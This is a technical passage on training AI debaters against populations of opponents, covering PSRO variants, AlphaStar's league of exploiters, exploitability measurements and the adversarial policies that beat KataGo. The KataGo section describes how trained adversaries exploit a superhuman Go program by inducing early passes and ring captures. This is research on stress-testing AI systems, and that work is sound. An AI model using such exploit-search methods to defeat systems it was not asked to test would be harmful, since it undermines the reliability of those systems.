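Lanctot and colleagues were wary of the equilibrium solver because it often gives many stored policies no weight. A new policy may then never meet them in training and may play badly against them. In a debate, a critic trained this way could lose the ability to catch an old trick that has dropped out of the proposers' mixture. The older critic that could catch it stays in the population, but the solver can give it weight again only if a proposer using the trick is also in the table. To keep every stored policy in training, Lanctot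 and colleagues guaranteed each one a minimum probability. In Leduc poker, a two-player game with six cards, exploitability was lowest when they reserved 40% of the probability for these minimums.

"A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning" also measured how badly policies can overfit to the opponents they trained with. Its experiments ran self-play in a laser-tag game with several random seeds, then paired players from different runs. Depending on the map, the two players' combined score was 34% to 72% lower than when both came from the same run. With a parallel version of PSRO, it was 5.5% to 15% lower. Being tagged costs no points, so the game is not zero-sum and the drop measures overfitting, not exploitability.

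In Leduc poker, PSRO's exploitability fell faster at first than that of neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) but levelled off at a higher value. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that this is because PSRO picks one whole policy at the start of each game, while NFSP's average network learns how to mix actions at each decision point. PSRO still scored better than NFSP against weak fixed opponents.

### When best responses are approximate

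The stopping test is less reliable when the oracle is a training run, because a run that finds no better policy may have missed one. Suppose that the critic in the toy debate never tries attacking the wording during training. PSRO then stops in the first iteration, with rigour against checking the algebra and an acceptance rate of 0.8. The measured exploitability is zero, although the true value is 0.4.

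Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Policy Space Response Oracles*, note that approximate best responses give only a lower bound on how much a player could gain. They use the term "resource-bounded" equilibrium for the point where training with the available resources finds no improvement. In a finite game, PSRO with an equilibrium solver still converges eventually if training always has some chance of finding an improvement where one exists. This weaker guarantee puts no limit on how long convergence takes, and a developer can't tell from a failed run whether the condition holds.

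The payoff table is approximate too. If the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, an average over 1,000 debates has a standard error of up to 0.016. When two policies score almost the same, errors of this size can change which one the solver gives more weight.

### Why exploitability can rise

Even with exact best responses, the exploitability of the double oracle's strategies can rise before it falls. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three strategies. The second strategy beats the first by 1, the third beats the second by 2, and the first and third draw. If both players start with the first strategy, each could gain 1 by switching to the second, so exploitability is 2. Both add the second strategy, and the solver puts all the weight on it because it beats the first. Each player could then gain 2 by switching to the third, so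 exploitability rises to 4. In a nine-strategy game of the same kind, exploitability rises in every iteration except the last.

The solver errs because it accounts only for opponents already in the population. McAleer and colleagues' anytime double oracle fixes this by solving a separate game for each player, in which that player is limited to its population but the opponent can play any strategy. In the example, this gives a mixture of two thirds the first strategy and one third the second, with an exploitability of 4/3. Adding strategies to the population then never raises exploitability, because the previous mixture is still available.

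Solving these games exactly is infeasible when the opponent's strategies are neural networks. The reinforcement-learning version, anytime PSRO, therefore trains one opponent continuously against the mixture while adjusting the mixture to resist that opponent. This doesn't strictly guarantee that exploitability never rises, but it rarely rose in the experiments. In a simple game with continuous actions, ordinary PSRO took about five million episodes to become as hard to exploit as its random starting policy. Anytime PSRO stayed less exploitable than ordinary PSRO throughout.

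A developer training debaters would almost certainly stop long before convergence. Bighashdel and colleagues point out that the least exploitable mixture of a population never becomes more exploitable as the population grows, whichever solver guided the training. A developer could therefore train with one solver and choose the mixture to deploy with another. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same separation, using a language model to design one solver for training and another for evaluation.

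### How large the population may need to be

An exact equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors requires all three strategies, and some games require far more. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) describes a game in which one player writes a string of k bits and the other tries to guess it. The writer can avoid being exploited only by choosing at random among all 2^k strings, so an exact equilibrium requires a population of that size. A much smaller population can come close to equilibrium. The exploitability of a population of t strings is roughly proportional to 1/t, because the guesser is unlikely to match a random choice among many strings.

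The bigger-number game has no such shortcut. Each player picks a whole number from 0 to n − 1, and the higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to pick the highest number. But when the largest number in the population is M, no best response exceeds M + 1, because a higher number would miss the extra point. The double oracle therefore climbs one number at a time. With only 20 binary digits per number, the climb takes about a million steps from 0, and about a third of that on average from random starting numbers.

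A debate could have the same structure if each style of argument lost to a slightly more elaborate one, but there is no evidence that debates do. Zhang and Sandholm report that in practice the algorithm tends to reach strong play within tens or hundreds of iterations, even in games too large to enumerate. They also mention self-play PSRO, a variant that adds randomised policies to the population. Language models suit this variant because they already randomise. In the toy debate, a single proposer that wrote rigorous answers half the time could replace two stored proposers.

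Another way to keep the population small is to use a diversity objective, which rewards a new policy for differing from the stored ones as well as for winning. Bighashdel and colleagues distinguish behavioural diversity, which compares what policies do, from response diversity, which compares their scores against the opponents in the population. A hundred critics that attack the wording in different phrases but get the same results have only behavioural diversity, and those after the first add no new information to the payoff table.

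According to the survey, Yao and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that varied scores don't guarantee a less exploitable population. They proposed rewarding policies that enlarge the policy hull, the set of strategies that mixtures of the population can produce. A larger hull can only help, since it gives the player more mixtures to choose from.

### Oracles with noise

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) approaches large games through regret instead of payoff tables. Standard no-regret methods keep a weight for every option, which is impossible when the options are all the sentences a debater might write. An oracle that returns the best response to the opponent's past play removes the need to store these weights, but fictitious play uses the same step, and an opponent can predict it. Chen and colleagues cite a theorem that, with only such an oracle,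 no efficient method can in general keep regret below the order of √N, where N is the number of options.

The follow-the-perturbed-leader method removes this obstacle by adding a random bonus to each option's past total before the oracle picks the highest. The opponent can no longer predict the choice, and expected regret after T rounds is at most of order √(T ln N). Because the bound depends on N only through its logarithm, it grows slowly with the number of possible responses. With N = 2^1000, ln N is only about 693, and if the constant were 1, the bound on average regret would fall to 0.01 after about seven million rounds. However, the analysis counts each oracle call as one unit of time, and for a debater each call could be a training run.

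The paper's own algorithm also controls internal regret, which is how much a player would have gained by replacing every use of one option with another. That helps in games that are not zero-sum. Chen and colleagues say that controlling ordinary regret is enough for debate.

The experiment tested whether noise helps language models debate. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge on 100 questions from the easier part of QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. One debater defended the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one, and only the debaters could read the passage. Debates lasted up to five rounds, and after each round the judge gave feedback and a probability for each answer. In the control condition, the debaters and judge always chose the most probable next word. The variants added random error to the probabilities the debaters saw, let the debaters sample their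 words at random, or did both.

The judge chose the correct answer more often in all three variants than in the control. The improvement was largest with both kinds of noise, but its one-tailed p-value of 0.045 would not be significant after a standard correction for testing three variants. More importantly, no model's weights changed and no debater carried anything over from one question to the next. The experiment therefore shows at most that some randomness helps within a debate. It did not test whether repeated play with a noisy oracle approaches an equilibrium.

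### Language models as oracles

A language model can also replace reinforcement learning as the oracle by writing each new strategy itself. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had Gemini 2.5 Pro write each policy as a Python program. The prompt gives the rules of the game and either the source code of the opponents in the current mixture or a summary of how they play. The researchers compared three oracles. One uses the model's first attempt, another asks for up to ten revisions while the program is losing to the mixture, and the third uses AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves many programs in parallel.

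They ran each for 20 iterations on two games. The first was rock-paper-scissors repeated 1,000 times, with 43 hand-written programs from past competitions as test opponents. The second was 100 hands of Leduc poker against three opponents: one that always calls, one that folds whenever it can, and a near-equilibrium strategy computed with CFR+, a regret-minimising algorithm. The table gives the average score per match and the loss to the most damaging test opponent.

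| Method | Rock-paper-scissors: average score | Rock-paper-scissors: worst loss | Poker: average score | Poker: worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs from AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| Programs with revisions | 159.8 | 37.7 | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| Programs from first attempts | 130.2 | 66.7 | 40.4 | 19.6 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 | 13.3 | 58.4 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) predicting each move | 193.2 | 67.2 | not tested | not tested |
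| Contextual regret minimisation | 164.8 | 16.3 | not tested | not tested |
| CFR+ | not tested | not tested | 39.8 | 0.0 |

The programs did far better than PSRO with neural networks in both games. In poker, the AlphaEvolve programs outscored CFR+ on average because they won more from the opponent that always calls. In rock-paper-scissors, though, a regret-minimising agent from earlier work beat every version on both measures. Leaving information about the opponents out of the prompt raised the worst loss for first attempts from 66.7 to 614.2.

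Hennes and colleagues refer to the worst loss as exploitability within the population. This is a much weaker test than standard exploitability, because the opponents are fixed and none were trained to beat these programs. The approach also requires a game that a short program can play well, and debate is not such a game.

For conversation, researchers have used written instructions as strategies, which leaves the models' weights unchanged. Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, used game solvers to choose instructions for language models that were scheduling meetings, trading fruit or debating. The resulting dialogue was less exploitable than dialogue without such guidance. *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025) applies PSRO to discussions in which models seek agreement, and uses written guidelines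 as best responses partly to avoid the expense of reinforcement learning. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) evolves a population of instructions for debating before a judge, but ranks them by Elo rating instead of solving for a mixture.

No published work appears to have trained the weights of language-model debaters or provers with PSRO. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) comes closest. It combines a population of language-model policies with a solver and a diversity measure, but its players are attackers and defenders in red-teaming dialogues. Kenton and colleagues trained their proposer and critic only against each other's current versions, which in PSRO's terms is a mixture with all its probability on the policy still in training. Whether a computed mixture of past opponents would produce less exploitable debaters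 is therefore untested.

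## AlphaStar's league

In 2019 DeepMind trained AlphaStar, a system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, against a population of stored players called a league, which grew to almost 900 players. AlphaStar's developers chose opponents by simpler rules than PSRO, which solves a payoff table to decide which players to train against. They also trained some agents only to find weaknesses in others. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reported that AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of ranked human players on the game's European server.

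In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings and raise armies until one of them has lost every building. Each plays one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg) and sees enemy units only when they are near its own. A match lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, each chosen from roughly 10^26 possibilities.

### Why self-play was not enough

StarCraft has many cycles of strategies. DeepMind's announcement *AlphaStar* (2019) illustrates this with three unit types that work like rock, paper and scissors. Self-play can therefore cycle through the same strategies, as it does in the toy debate. DeepMind tried fictitious self-play first, but it did not produce strong agents.

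The other difficulty was finding good strategies at all. Suppose an agent has learned to fight well with ground units. If it builds aircraft instead, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so training discourages this. It would discover that aircraft can be strong only if it happened to build them and fly them well over thousands of steps. Self-play doesn't help, because the opponent can't use aircraft well either. DeepMind also describes a vicious circle in which training favours the strategies that are easiest to improve, so the agent stops practising the others and they look even worse.

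### Starting from human games

AlphaStar began by imitating people. Its networks learned to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded matches between players from the top 22%. In most of this training, the network also received a summary of the human player's strategy, including the first 20 buildings and units. A single network could then play many strategies, depending on the summary. After further training on 16,000 games won by very strong players, the imitation agents ranked above 84% of human players.

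Reinforcement learning started from these agents. To stop it from discarding human strategies, the developers penalised each agent when its action probabilities differed from the imitation agent's. They measured the difference by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. Developers often use the same kind of penalty when training language models. The main agents also earned extra reward in some games for following a strategy summary drawn at random from the human data.

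### Three kinds of agent

DeepMind compares the league to practising with friends, where a good training partner tries to expose a player's flaws rather than beat everyone. The league therefore had main agents, which tried to beat all opponents, and two kinds of exploiter, which tried to expose other agents' flaws.

| Agent | Whom it plays | When a frozen copy joins the league | When it restarts from the imitation agent |
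|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Current main agents (35% of games); all stored players, with harder ones more likely (50%); past main exploiters and old main agents it can no longer beat (15%) | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, with practice against their older copies while it is weak | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Whenever a copy joins |
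| League exploiter | All stored players, with harder ones more likely | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | With probability 25% whenever a copy joins |

A main agent plays 15% of its games against forgotten opponents and strong exploiters, or against itself if there are none. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) calculated in *TStarBot-X* that 2 billion steps took AlphaStar about 12 hours. At that rate, a main exploiter had about a day to find a weakness before it restarted, and a league exploiter restarted every two days on average.

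Main exploiters look for flaws in the current main agents, while league exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the league can beat. Both may find narrow tricks that a prepared opponent would easily defeat, which is acceptable because the developers never deploy the exploiters. Restarting the exploiters makes them more likely to find different tricks.

The league also differs from fictitious play in that its final product is the latest main agent rather than a random draw from past policies. A main agent never restarts and keeps playing against the whole league, so a single network has to learn to cope with all the opponents in it.

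### Prioritized fictitious self-play

Drawing opponents equally from all stored players wastes many games on opponents that the agent already beats almost every time. Prioritized fictitious self-play uses the agent's results to choose more useful ones. If w(B) is the learning agent's win rate against opponent B, it meets B with probability

f(w(B)) / Σ f(w(C))

where the sum runs over every candidate C. Vinyals and colleagues use two weighting functions:

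f_hard(w) = (1 − w)^p

f_var(w) = w(1 − w)

The first favours the hardest opponents, more strongly as p increases, while the second favours opponents near the agent's own level. The following table assumes four stored opponents and p = 2, the value used in DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, an open-source version of the league.

| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Chance of meeting it, equal weights | With f_hard | With f_var |
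|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25% | 0.2% | 8.7% |
| 80% | 25% | 3.6% | 29.2% |
| 50% | 25% | 22.7% | 45.7% |
| 10% | 25% | 73.5% | 16.4% |

The developers used f_hard by default. They used f_var for main exploiters and struggling main agents, because an agent that loses nearly every game learns little from its losses.

The weighting matters most when a league contains one rare but damaging exploiter. Suppose a main agent wins 95% of its games against 899 stored players and 10% against one exploiter. Equal weighting trains for the best average result, and the agent meets the exploiter only once in 900 games. Its average win rate is still 94.9%, so fixing the flaw would barely raise it. With f_hard and p = 2, the exploiter takes up 26% of the agent's games, which brings training closer to optimizing the worst case.

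The rule uses only the agent's own win rates, so it is simpler than solving a payoff table. But the hardest opponents do not generally form an equilibrium mixture, and the convergence proofs for fictitious play do not cover this weighting.

### What the ablations measured

Vinyals and colleagues trained versions of the system with some parts removed to find out which ones mattered. These experiments used only Protoss-against-Protoss games on one map and stopped after 10 billion steps, roughly a twentieth of the steps a main agent took in the full run. The first comparison left out all exploiters and varied how main agents chose opponents.

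| Opponents | Test Elo | Minimum win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past players equally (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past players, prioritized | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half prioritized | 1,540 | 71% |

Test Elo measures strength against a fixed set of 17 agents trained to follow particular strategies and 40 early players from the full league. Under the logistic formula in the paper's Methods, an agent that leads by d points should win a fraction 1/(1 + e^(−d/400)) of its games. Self-play's lead of 376 points over fictitious self-play implies a win rate of about 72%. The mix leads self-play by only 21 points, which implies a win rate of about 51%. Although each rating rests on 11,000 games, a gap that small could easily change if the researchers repeated the training.

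The other column measures forgetting as an agent's worst result against any of its past versions, averaged over training. Self-play scored 46%, so there was typically an older version that the current agent could not reliably beat. The mix kept self-play's speed and largely avoided this problem. The Elo scores alone would give little reason to store past opponents.

A second comparison added the exploiters.

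| League | Main agent's test Elo | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1,824 | 62% |

Relative population performance compares whole leagues. The researchers tabulate the win rates of league A's players against league B's, then find the best mixture of players for each league to use against the other's best mixture. League A's score is its expected win rate when both leagues play these mixtures. For example, in rock-paper-scissors, suppose league A contains Rock and Paper, league B contains Rock and Scissors, and a draw counts as half a win. Each league then plays Rock two thirds of the time, and A scores 67%.

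A high score means that a league can exploit the other and is hard for the other to exploit. The score is closer to a measure of exploitability than Elo is, but it considers only strategies that one of the leagues has already found, so a weakness that neither has discovered doesn't affect it.

The exploiters improved both measures substantially. They also add agents to train, so part of the gain may come from extra experience rather than from the exploiters' special role. Han and colleagues conjectured that a main agent would do about as well if it replaced its games against league exploiters with the same number of self-play games. They did not test this directly, and league exploiters had been weak in their own smaller system.

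Human data made an even larger difference. Test Elo was 149 without any human data and 936 with imitation alone. Reinforcement learning that started from imitation added only 84 points, reaching 1,020, without the penalty for departing from human play. Adding the penalty raised Elo to 1,400, and adding the strategy summaries raised it to 1,540.

In the full run, the Protoss players formed around 3,000,000 three-player cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 that consisted entirely of main agents. These counts include only cycles in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. Vinyals and colleagues also computed an equilibrium mixture over the stored players at different points in training. It gave most of the weight to recent players, so the main agents had mostly kept the ability to beat their predecessors.

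### What the league cost and how it fared against people

The full league trained 12 agents at a time, with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each race. Each agent played 16,000 matches at once and used 32 of Google's third-generation TPU chips for 44 days, or almost 17,000 chip-days across all 12 agents. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that having three agent types greatly increases the computation. The developers also used around 130 million full games between agents to analyse the league.

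The final agents played 30 games per race on the public ladder, which matches players of similar rating. They won 25 as Protoss and 18 each as Terran and Zerg. AlphaStar played anonymously, so opponents had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) reviewed the published games and found that Grandmaster players had easily beaten AlphaStar with uncommon strategies, including the cannon rush, an early attack with defensive towers built near the opponent's base. DeepMind's 17 strategy-following test agents had included a cannon rusher, but doing well against a trained agent apparently didn't guarantee a good defence against a person using the same strategy.

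### Later leagues

Han and colleagues at Tencent tried to reproduce the league with 288 GPUs, using only the Zerg race and one map. Within five days, nearly all their agents were building the same five types of unit. Giving the exploiters as many training steps as AlphaStar's exploiters had would have taken more than ten days per restart. With fewer steps, they were too weak to challenge the main agent.

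They solved this by giving the exploiters a better start. They trained six imitation agents on human games featuring particular units or tactics, and started some exploiters from those. Other exploiters continued from earlier ones that had done well. The resulting league used many more kinds of unit. However, variety may matter less when both players are Zerg, since AlphaStar itself used only four types of unit in such games against people.

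The new exploiters also created a problem, because the main agent could overfit to one of them. One strong exploiter would wall off its base and then attack by air. For a while, the main agent responded to any wall by building air defences, even if it had seen no sign of aircraft.

Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, re-implemented AlphaStar's league and found, as Vinyals and colleagues had, that the main exploiters became less successful over time. Vinyals and colleagues had taken this as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust. Huang and colleagues suspected instead that the exploiters were missing weaknesses that still existed, because searching the whole strategy space against a strong opponent had become too hard.

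Huang and colleagues therefore gave most exploiters a particular strategy to pursue until the next restart. Some exploiters started from the latest main agent and refined a strategy that agent already won with often. Others started from the imitation agent and learned a strategy that the main agent executed poorly. They also trained all agents to predict what the opponent was building and rewarded them for scouting.

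After ten days of training with the same computing resources, the two main agents played against every player from both leagues. The new agent won 84.1% of its games on average, compared with 70.2% for the re-implemented AlphaStar. Against each agent's toughest opponent, the new agent won 44% of games and AlphaStar won 1%, a weakness that AlphaStar's average almost completely hid. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the exploiters, because the new agent also had opponent prediction. However, in five-day tests without opponent prediction, exploiters with assigned strategies improved the main agent.

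Huang and colleagues also tested repeated play against the same opponent, which the ladder games had not measured. After 50 days of training, their agent played three professionals 20 times each on one map, with both sides playing Protoss. The professionals could study replays between games, and two of them chose to be paid more for winning. The agent did well at first, but its win rate fell as the players learned how it played. It won 10 of 20 games against two of them and 12 of 20 against the third. Nobody found a strategy that beat it every time, although each player had only 20 games to look for one, far fewer than an exploiter plays in training.

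### When a population is needed

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation of why some games need a population and others don't. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height is general skill and width is how many strategies of similar skill beat one another in cycles. Very weak and very strong strategies form few cycles, so the top is narrow at both ends and wide in the middle.

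In the simplest version of this picture, strategies form layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles occur only within a layer. For example, one layer might consist of rock, paper and scissors. If each new policy has to beat every policy in the population, training with a population of one can cycle through this layer forever. Once the population contains all three strategies, nothing in the layer beats them all, so the next policy must come from a higher layer. More generally, the population must be at least as large as the largest layer that training still has to pass through, so self-play is enough if every layer contains only one strategy.

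This also suggests why imitation helped AlphaStar. An agent that starts from competent human play begins above the widest part of the top, so it needs fewer stored opponents from there. But a developer can't use the result to work out how many to store, because finding the width of a layer would require searching the whole game.

The middle of the spinning top can be extremely wide. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that if both players can send each other n bits while either can still win, the game contains a cycle of 2^n strategies. In the proof, each strategy first signals its identity through its moves, and the players then win or lose on purpose according to a prearranged table. Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Debate would also meet this condition if debaters could exchange text and then concede. These cycles consist of weak strategies, so they don't show that good debaters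 would cycle.

The experiments mostly support the picture for small board games such as tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. The researchers sampled about 1,000 players per game and repeatedly replaced the oldest member of a population with the weakest player that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, while those above a critical size nearly always reached the strongest strategies. The StarCraft evidence is less direct because it comes from AlphaStar's own league, whose players trained to beat their predecessors, so the shape may reflect the training method more than the game.

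In some games, the variety of useful strategies does not shrink as players improve. In Colonel Blotto, where players secretly divide troops among several battlefields, stronger play requires mixing more strategies. Kuhn poker, a simplified game with three cards, seems to be similar. The toy debate, whose only equilibrium is mixed, is closer to these games. If real debates are too, training that starts from a capable language model would still need varied opponents.

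## How exploitable self-play policies are in card games and Go

Nobody can compute a best response in StarCraft, so AlphaStar's developers could compare their agents only with strategies already known. In small games, a computer can find the best response exactly, and for years researchers did this mostly in toy card games such as Leduc poker. In large games, they train an adversary against a frozen player and measure how often the adversary wins. In recent exact calculations, simple self-play with the right settings did better than methods designed to find equilibria. But trained adversaries have beaten one of the strongest self-play programs ever built.

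### Simple self-play against the game-theoretic methods

Many researchers believed that ordinary reinforcement learning in self-play fails when players have hidden information, because best responses then cycle, so they built alternatives from fictitious play, the double oracle algorithm and counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). CFR tracks regret separately for each situation a player can distinguish, and its average strategy converges to an equilibrium. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026) hypothesised instead that well-tuned policy-gradient methods do at least as well as these alternatives. Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the probability of each action according to how well it scores.

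A fair test needs games that are large enough to challenge a neural network but small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. Rudolph and colleagues wrote code that does this in under two minutes for five games. One is a version of liar's dice in which each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice, and the players make ever higher claims about all four dice until one calls the other a liar. The other four are two versions each of tic-tac-toe and Hex, played on three-by-three boards with the opponent's pieces hidden. A player who picks an occupied cell tries again in one version and loses the turn in the other. The five games have between 6 million and 27 million distinguishable situations, compared with 936 in Leduc poker.

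The researchers compared seven algorithms.

| Algorithm | Approach | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent | Policy gradients in self-play | Lowest overall, with little difference among the three |
| R-NaD | Self-play with a penalty built into the rewards | Close to the best in a few cases, usually higher |
| Neural fictitious self-play | Fictitious play | Close to the best in a few cases, usually higher |
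| PSRO | Double oracle | High in most games, though some runs solved one version of Hex |
| ESCHER | CFR | High in every game |

For each pairing of game and algorithm, the researchers tried 50 combinations of settings with three random seeds each, then reran the best five with ten new seeds each. This took 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps each, 5,250 for tuning and 1,750 for the final evaluation.

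Rudolph and colleagues halve the usual difference between best-response scores, so exploitability in these games runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a best-responding opponent always wins. PSRO with its median settings had an exploitability of at least 0.98 in all four board games. In direct matches, where a win scores 1 and a loss −1, magnetic mirror descent beat neural fictitious self-play by 0.09 to 0.30 per game and PSRO by 0.28 to 0.49.

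PSRO probably did poorly partly because of the budget of 10 million steps, which allows either many short best-response runs or a few long ones. Longer runs made the results worse. But fictitious play converges slowly even with exact best responses. In tests by Rudolph and colleagues, 512 rounds with exact responses still left an exploitability of 0.10 in one version of tic-tac-toe and 0.29 in the other. A variant of CFR got below 0.001 in both games with the same number of iterations.

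Rudolph and colleagues don't consider their hypothesis established. Four of the five games are very similar, and they tested the original versions of PSRO and neural fictitious self-play, not the dozens of later variants. Preliminary runs also suggested that every algorithm would keep improving beyond 10 million steps. Policy gradients didn't reach equilibrium either. The researchers tested their magnetic mirror descent code against trained opponents and estimated its exploitability at about 0.14 in one version of tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in one version of Hex. Those opponents were not perfect, so the true exploitability could be higher.

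### How a penalty stops the cycling

Policy gradients may have a bad reputation partly because PPO was run with too small an entropy bonus, a term that rewards a policy for keeping its choices random. Rudolph and colleagues got the lowest average exploitability when the weight on this bonus was between 0.05 and 0.2, but the defaults in seven popular software libraries are between 0 and 0.01. An earlier comparison used the defaults of one of these libraries, which include no entropy bonus, and found that training did not reliably make PPO less exploitable.

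That comparison comes from Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria...*, which introduced magnetic mirror descent. At each step, a player with current policy πₜ switches to the policy π that maximises

E[q(a)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ)

E[q(a)] is the expected reward of an action a drawn from π, given how the opponent currently plays. The first penalty, with strength α, keeps the policy near a fixed reference policy ρ, called the magnet. The second limits how far the policy moves in one step, and η is the step size. PPO has similar parts. Its entropy bonus acts much like a magnet that gives every action the same probability, and it also limits the size of each update.

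The magnet stops the cycling, which limiting the step size doesn't do. In the toy debate, each player's gains push the pair of strategies sideways around the equilibrium, never towards it, however small the steps. The magnet adds a pull towards a fixed point, which shifts the centre of the circle slightly and makes each turn smaller than the last. Sokota and colleagues also give a version of their update for ordinary numerical parameters, which can be applied directly to p and q. With a step size of 0.1, a magnet at even odds and α = 0.1, this version halves the distance from the centre about every 103 steps, whereas without the magnet the distance grows.

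Sokota and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the largest entry in the payoff table is L in absolute value and both players use the update above with a step size η of at most α/L², the divergence between their current strategies and the resting point shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ηα per step. This is last-iterate convergence, so a developer could deploy the latest policy without storing or averaging old ones.

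The resting point is an equilibrium of the penalised game, in which each player maximises its reward minus α times its divergence from the magnet. If the magnet gives every option equal probability, this is a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player chooses each option with probability proportional to e^(payoff/α). Better options are then more likely, but worse ones keep some probability. This pair of strategies is still somewhat exploitable in the original game. The table shows the effect on the toy debate, with exploitability defined as the full difference between the best-response scores. The last column uses the largest step size the theorem allows.

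| α | Proposer is rigorous | Critic checks the algebra | Exploitability | Steps guaranteed to halve the divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.524 | 0.495 | 0.055 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.551 | 0.400 | 0.025 | 45 |
| 0.01 | 0.506 | 0.375 | 0.002 | about 4,400 |

A weaker penalty therefore brings the resting point closer to the true equilibrium but makes convergence much slower. *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2023) notes that equilibria of such penalised games can have arbitrarily low exploitability. To approach the true equilibrium without training slowly from the start, a developer can reduce α over time or let the magnet trail behind the current policy. Sokota and colleagues tried both methods in four small games. Both did about as well as CFR or better, but worse than CFR+, an improved version of CFR. According to *NashDreamer* (2026), however, there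 is no known proof that either variant converges.

In the KL penalty common in language-model training, the magnet is the model from which training started. Developers mostly use it to keep the text sensible, but in a debate it should also dampen cycles if it is strong enough for the step size. If a whole response counts as one action, the resting point gives each response y a probability proportional to

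ρ(y) · e^(q(y)/α)

where ρ(y) is its probability under the starting model. Sokota and colleagues' theorem also covers magnets like this one, which favour some options over others, but the resting point can then be much more exploitable. Suppose that the starting proposer in the toy debate is slick 90% of the time and the starting critic picks its two attacks equally often. With α = 0.1, the trained proposer is rigorous only 44% of the time, and the pair's exploitability is 0.13 instead of 0.025. A good argument that the starting model would almost never write is also likely to stay rare.

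*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) applies the magnetic idea to language models, in a game where players write responses and compete to have theirs preferred. Its method converges in the last iterate to the equilibrium of the original game, not the penalised one. In debate, each player also has to answer the other's arguments. The proofs for small games don't show that large networks would converge in debate.

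### The attacks on KataGo

Cycles are a less obvious danger in Go, where both players see the whole board and neither needs to randomise. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses the network to look ahead. The amount of search is measured in visits per move. Even without search, KataGo is competitive with top professionals.

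Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position but not see its weights. They learned only from their own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict its replies when looking ahead. An untrained adversary would lose every game against the full program, so training started with older versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary's win rate rose.

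The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo running without search. Training it took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing before the result was settled, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

Repeating the attack on the patched program produced a very different adversary. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. This cyclic attack (named after the shape, not after cycles of strategies) also worked on the unpatched program.

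| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so more search is not a practical defence. Training the adversary used 14.0% as much compute as training KataGo.

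These win rates put a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability, because a stronger adversary could win more often. If the players take each colour equally often, the value of Go is half a win per game. A program that loses 97.3% of its games to an adversary therefore has an exploitability of at least 0.47, out of a possible 0.5.

The adversary is a weak Go player that loses to human amateurs. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals who would easily beat those amateurs. This cycle is hard to reconcile with the simplest spinning-top picture, in which every player in a higher layer beats every player in a lower one. Wang and colleagues say it shows that strong play in Go has more such cycles than Czarnecki and colleagues had suggested.

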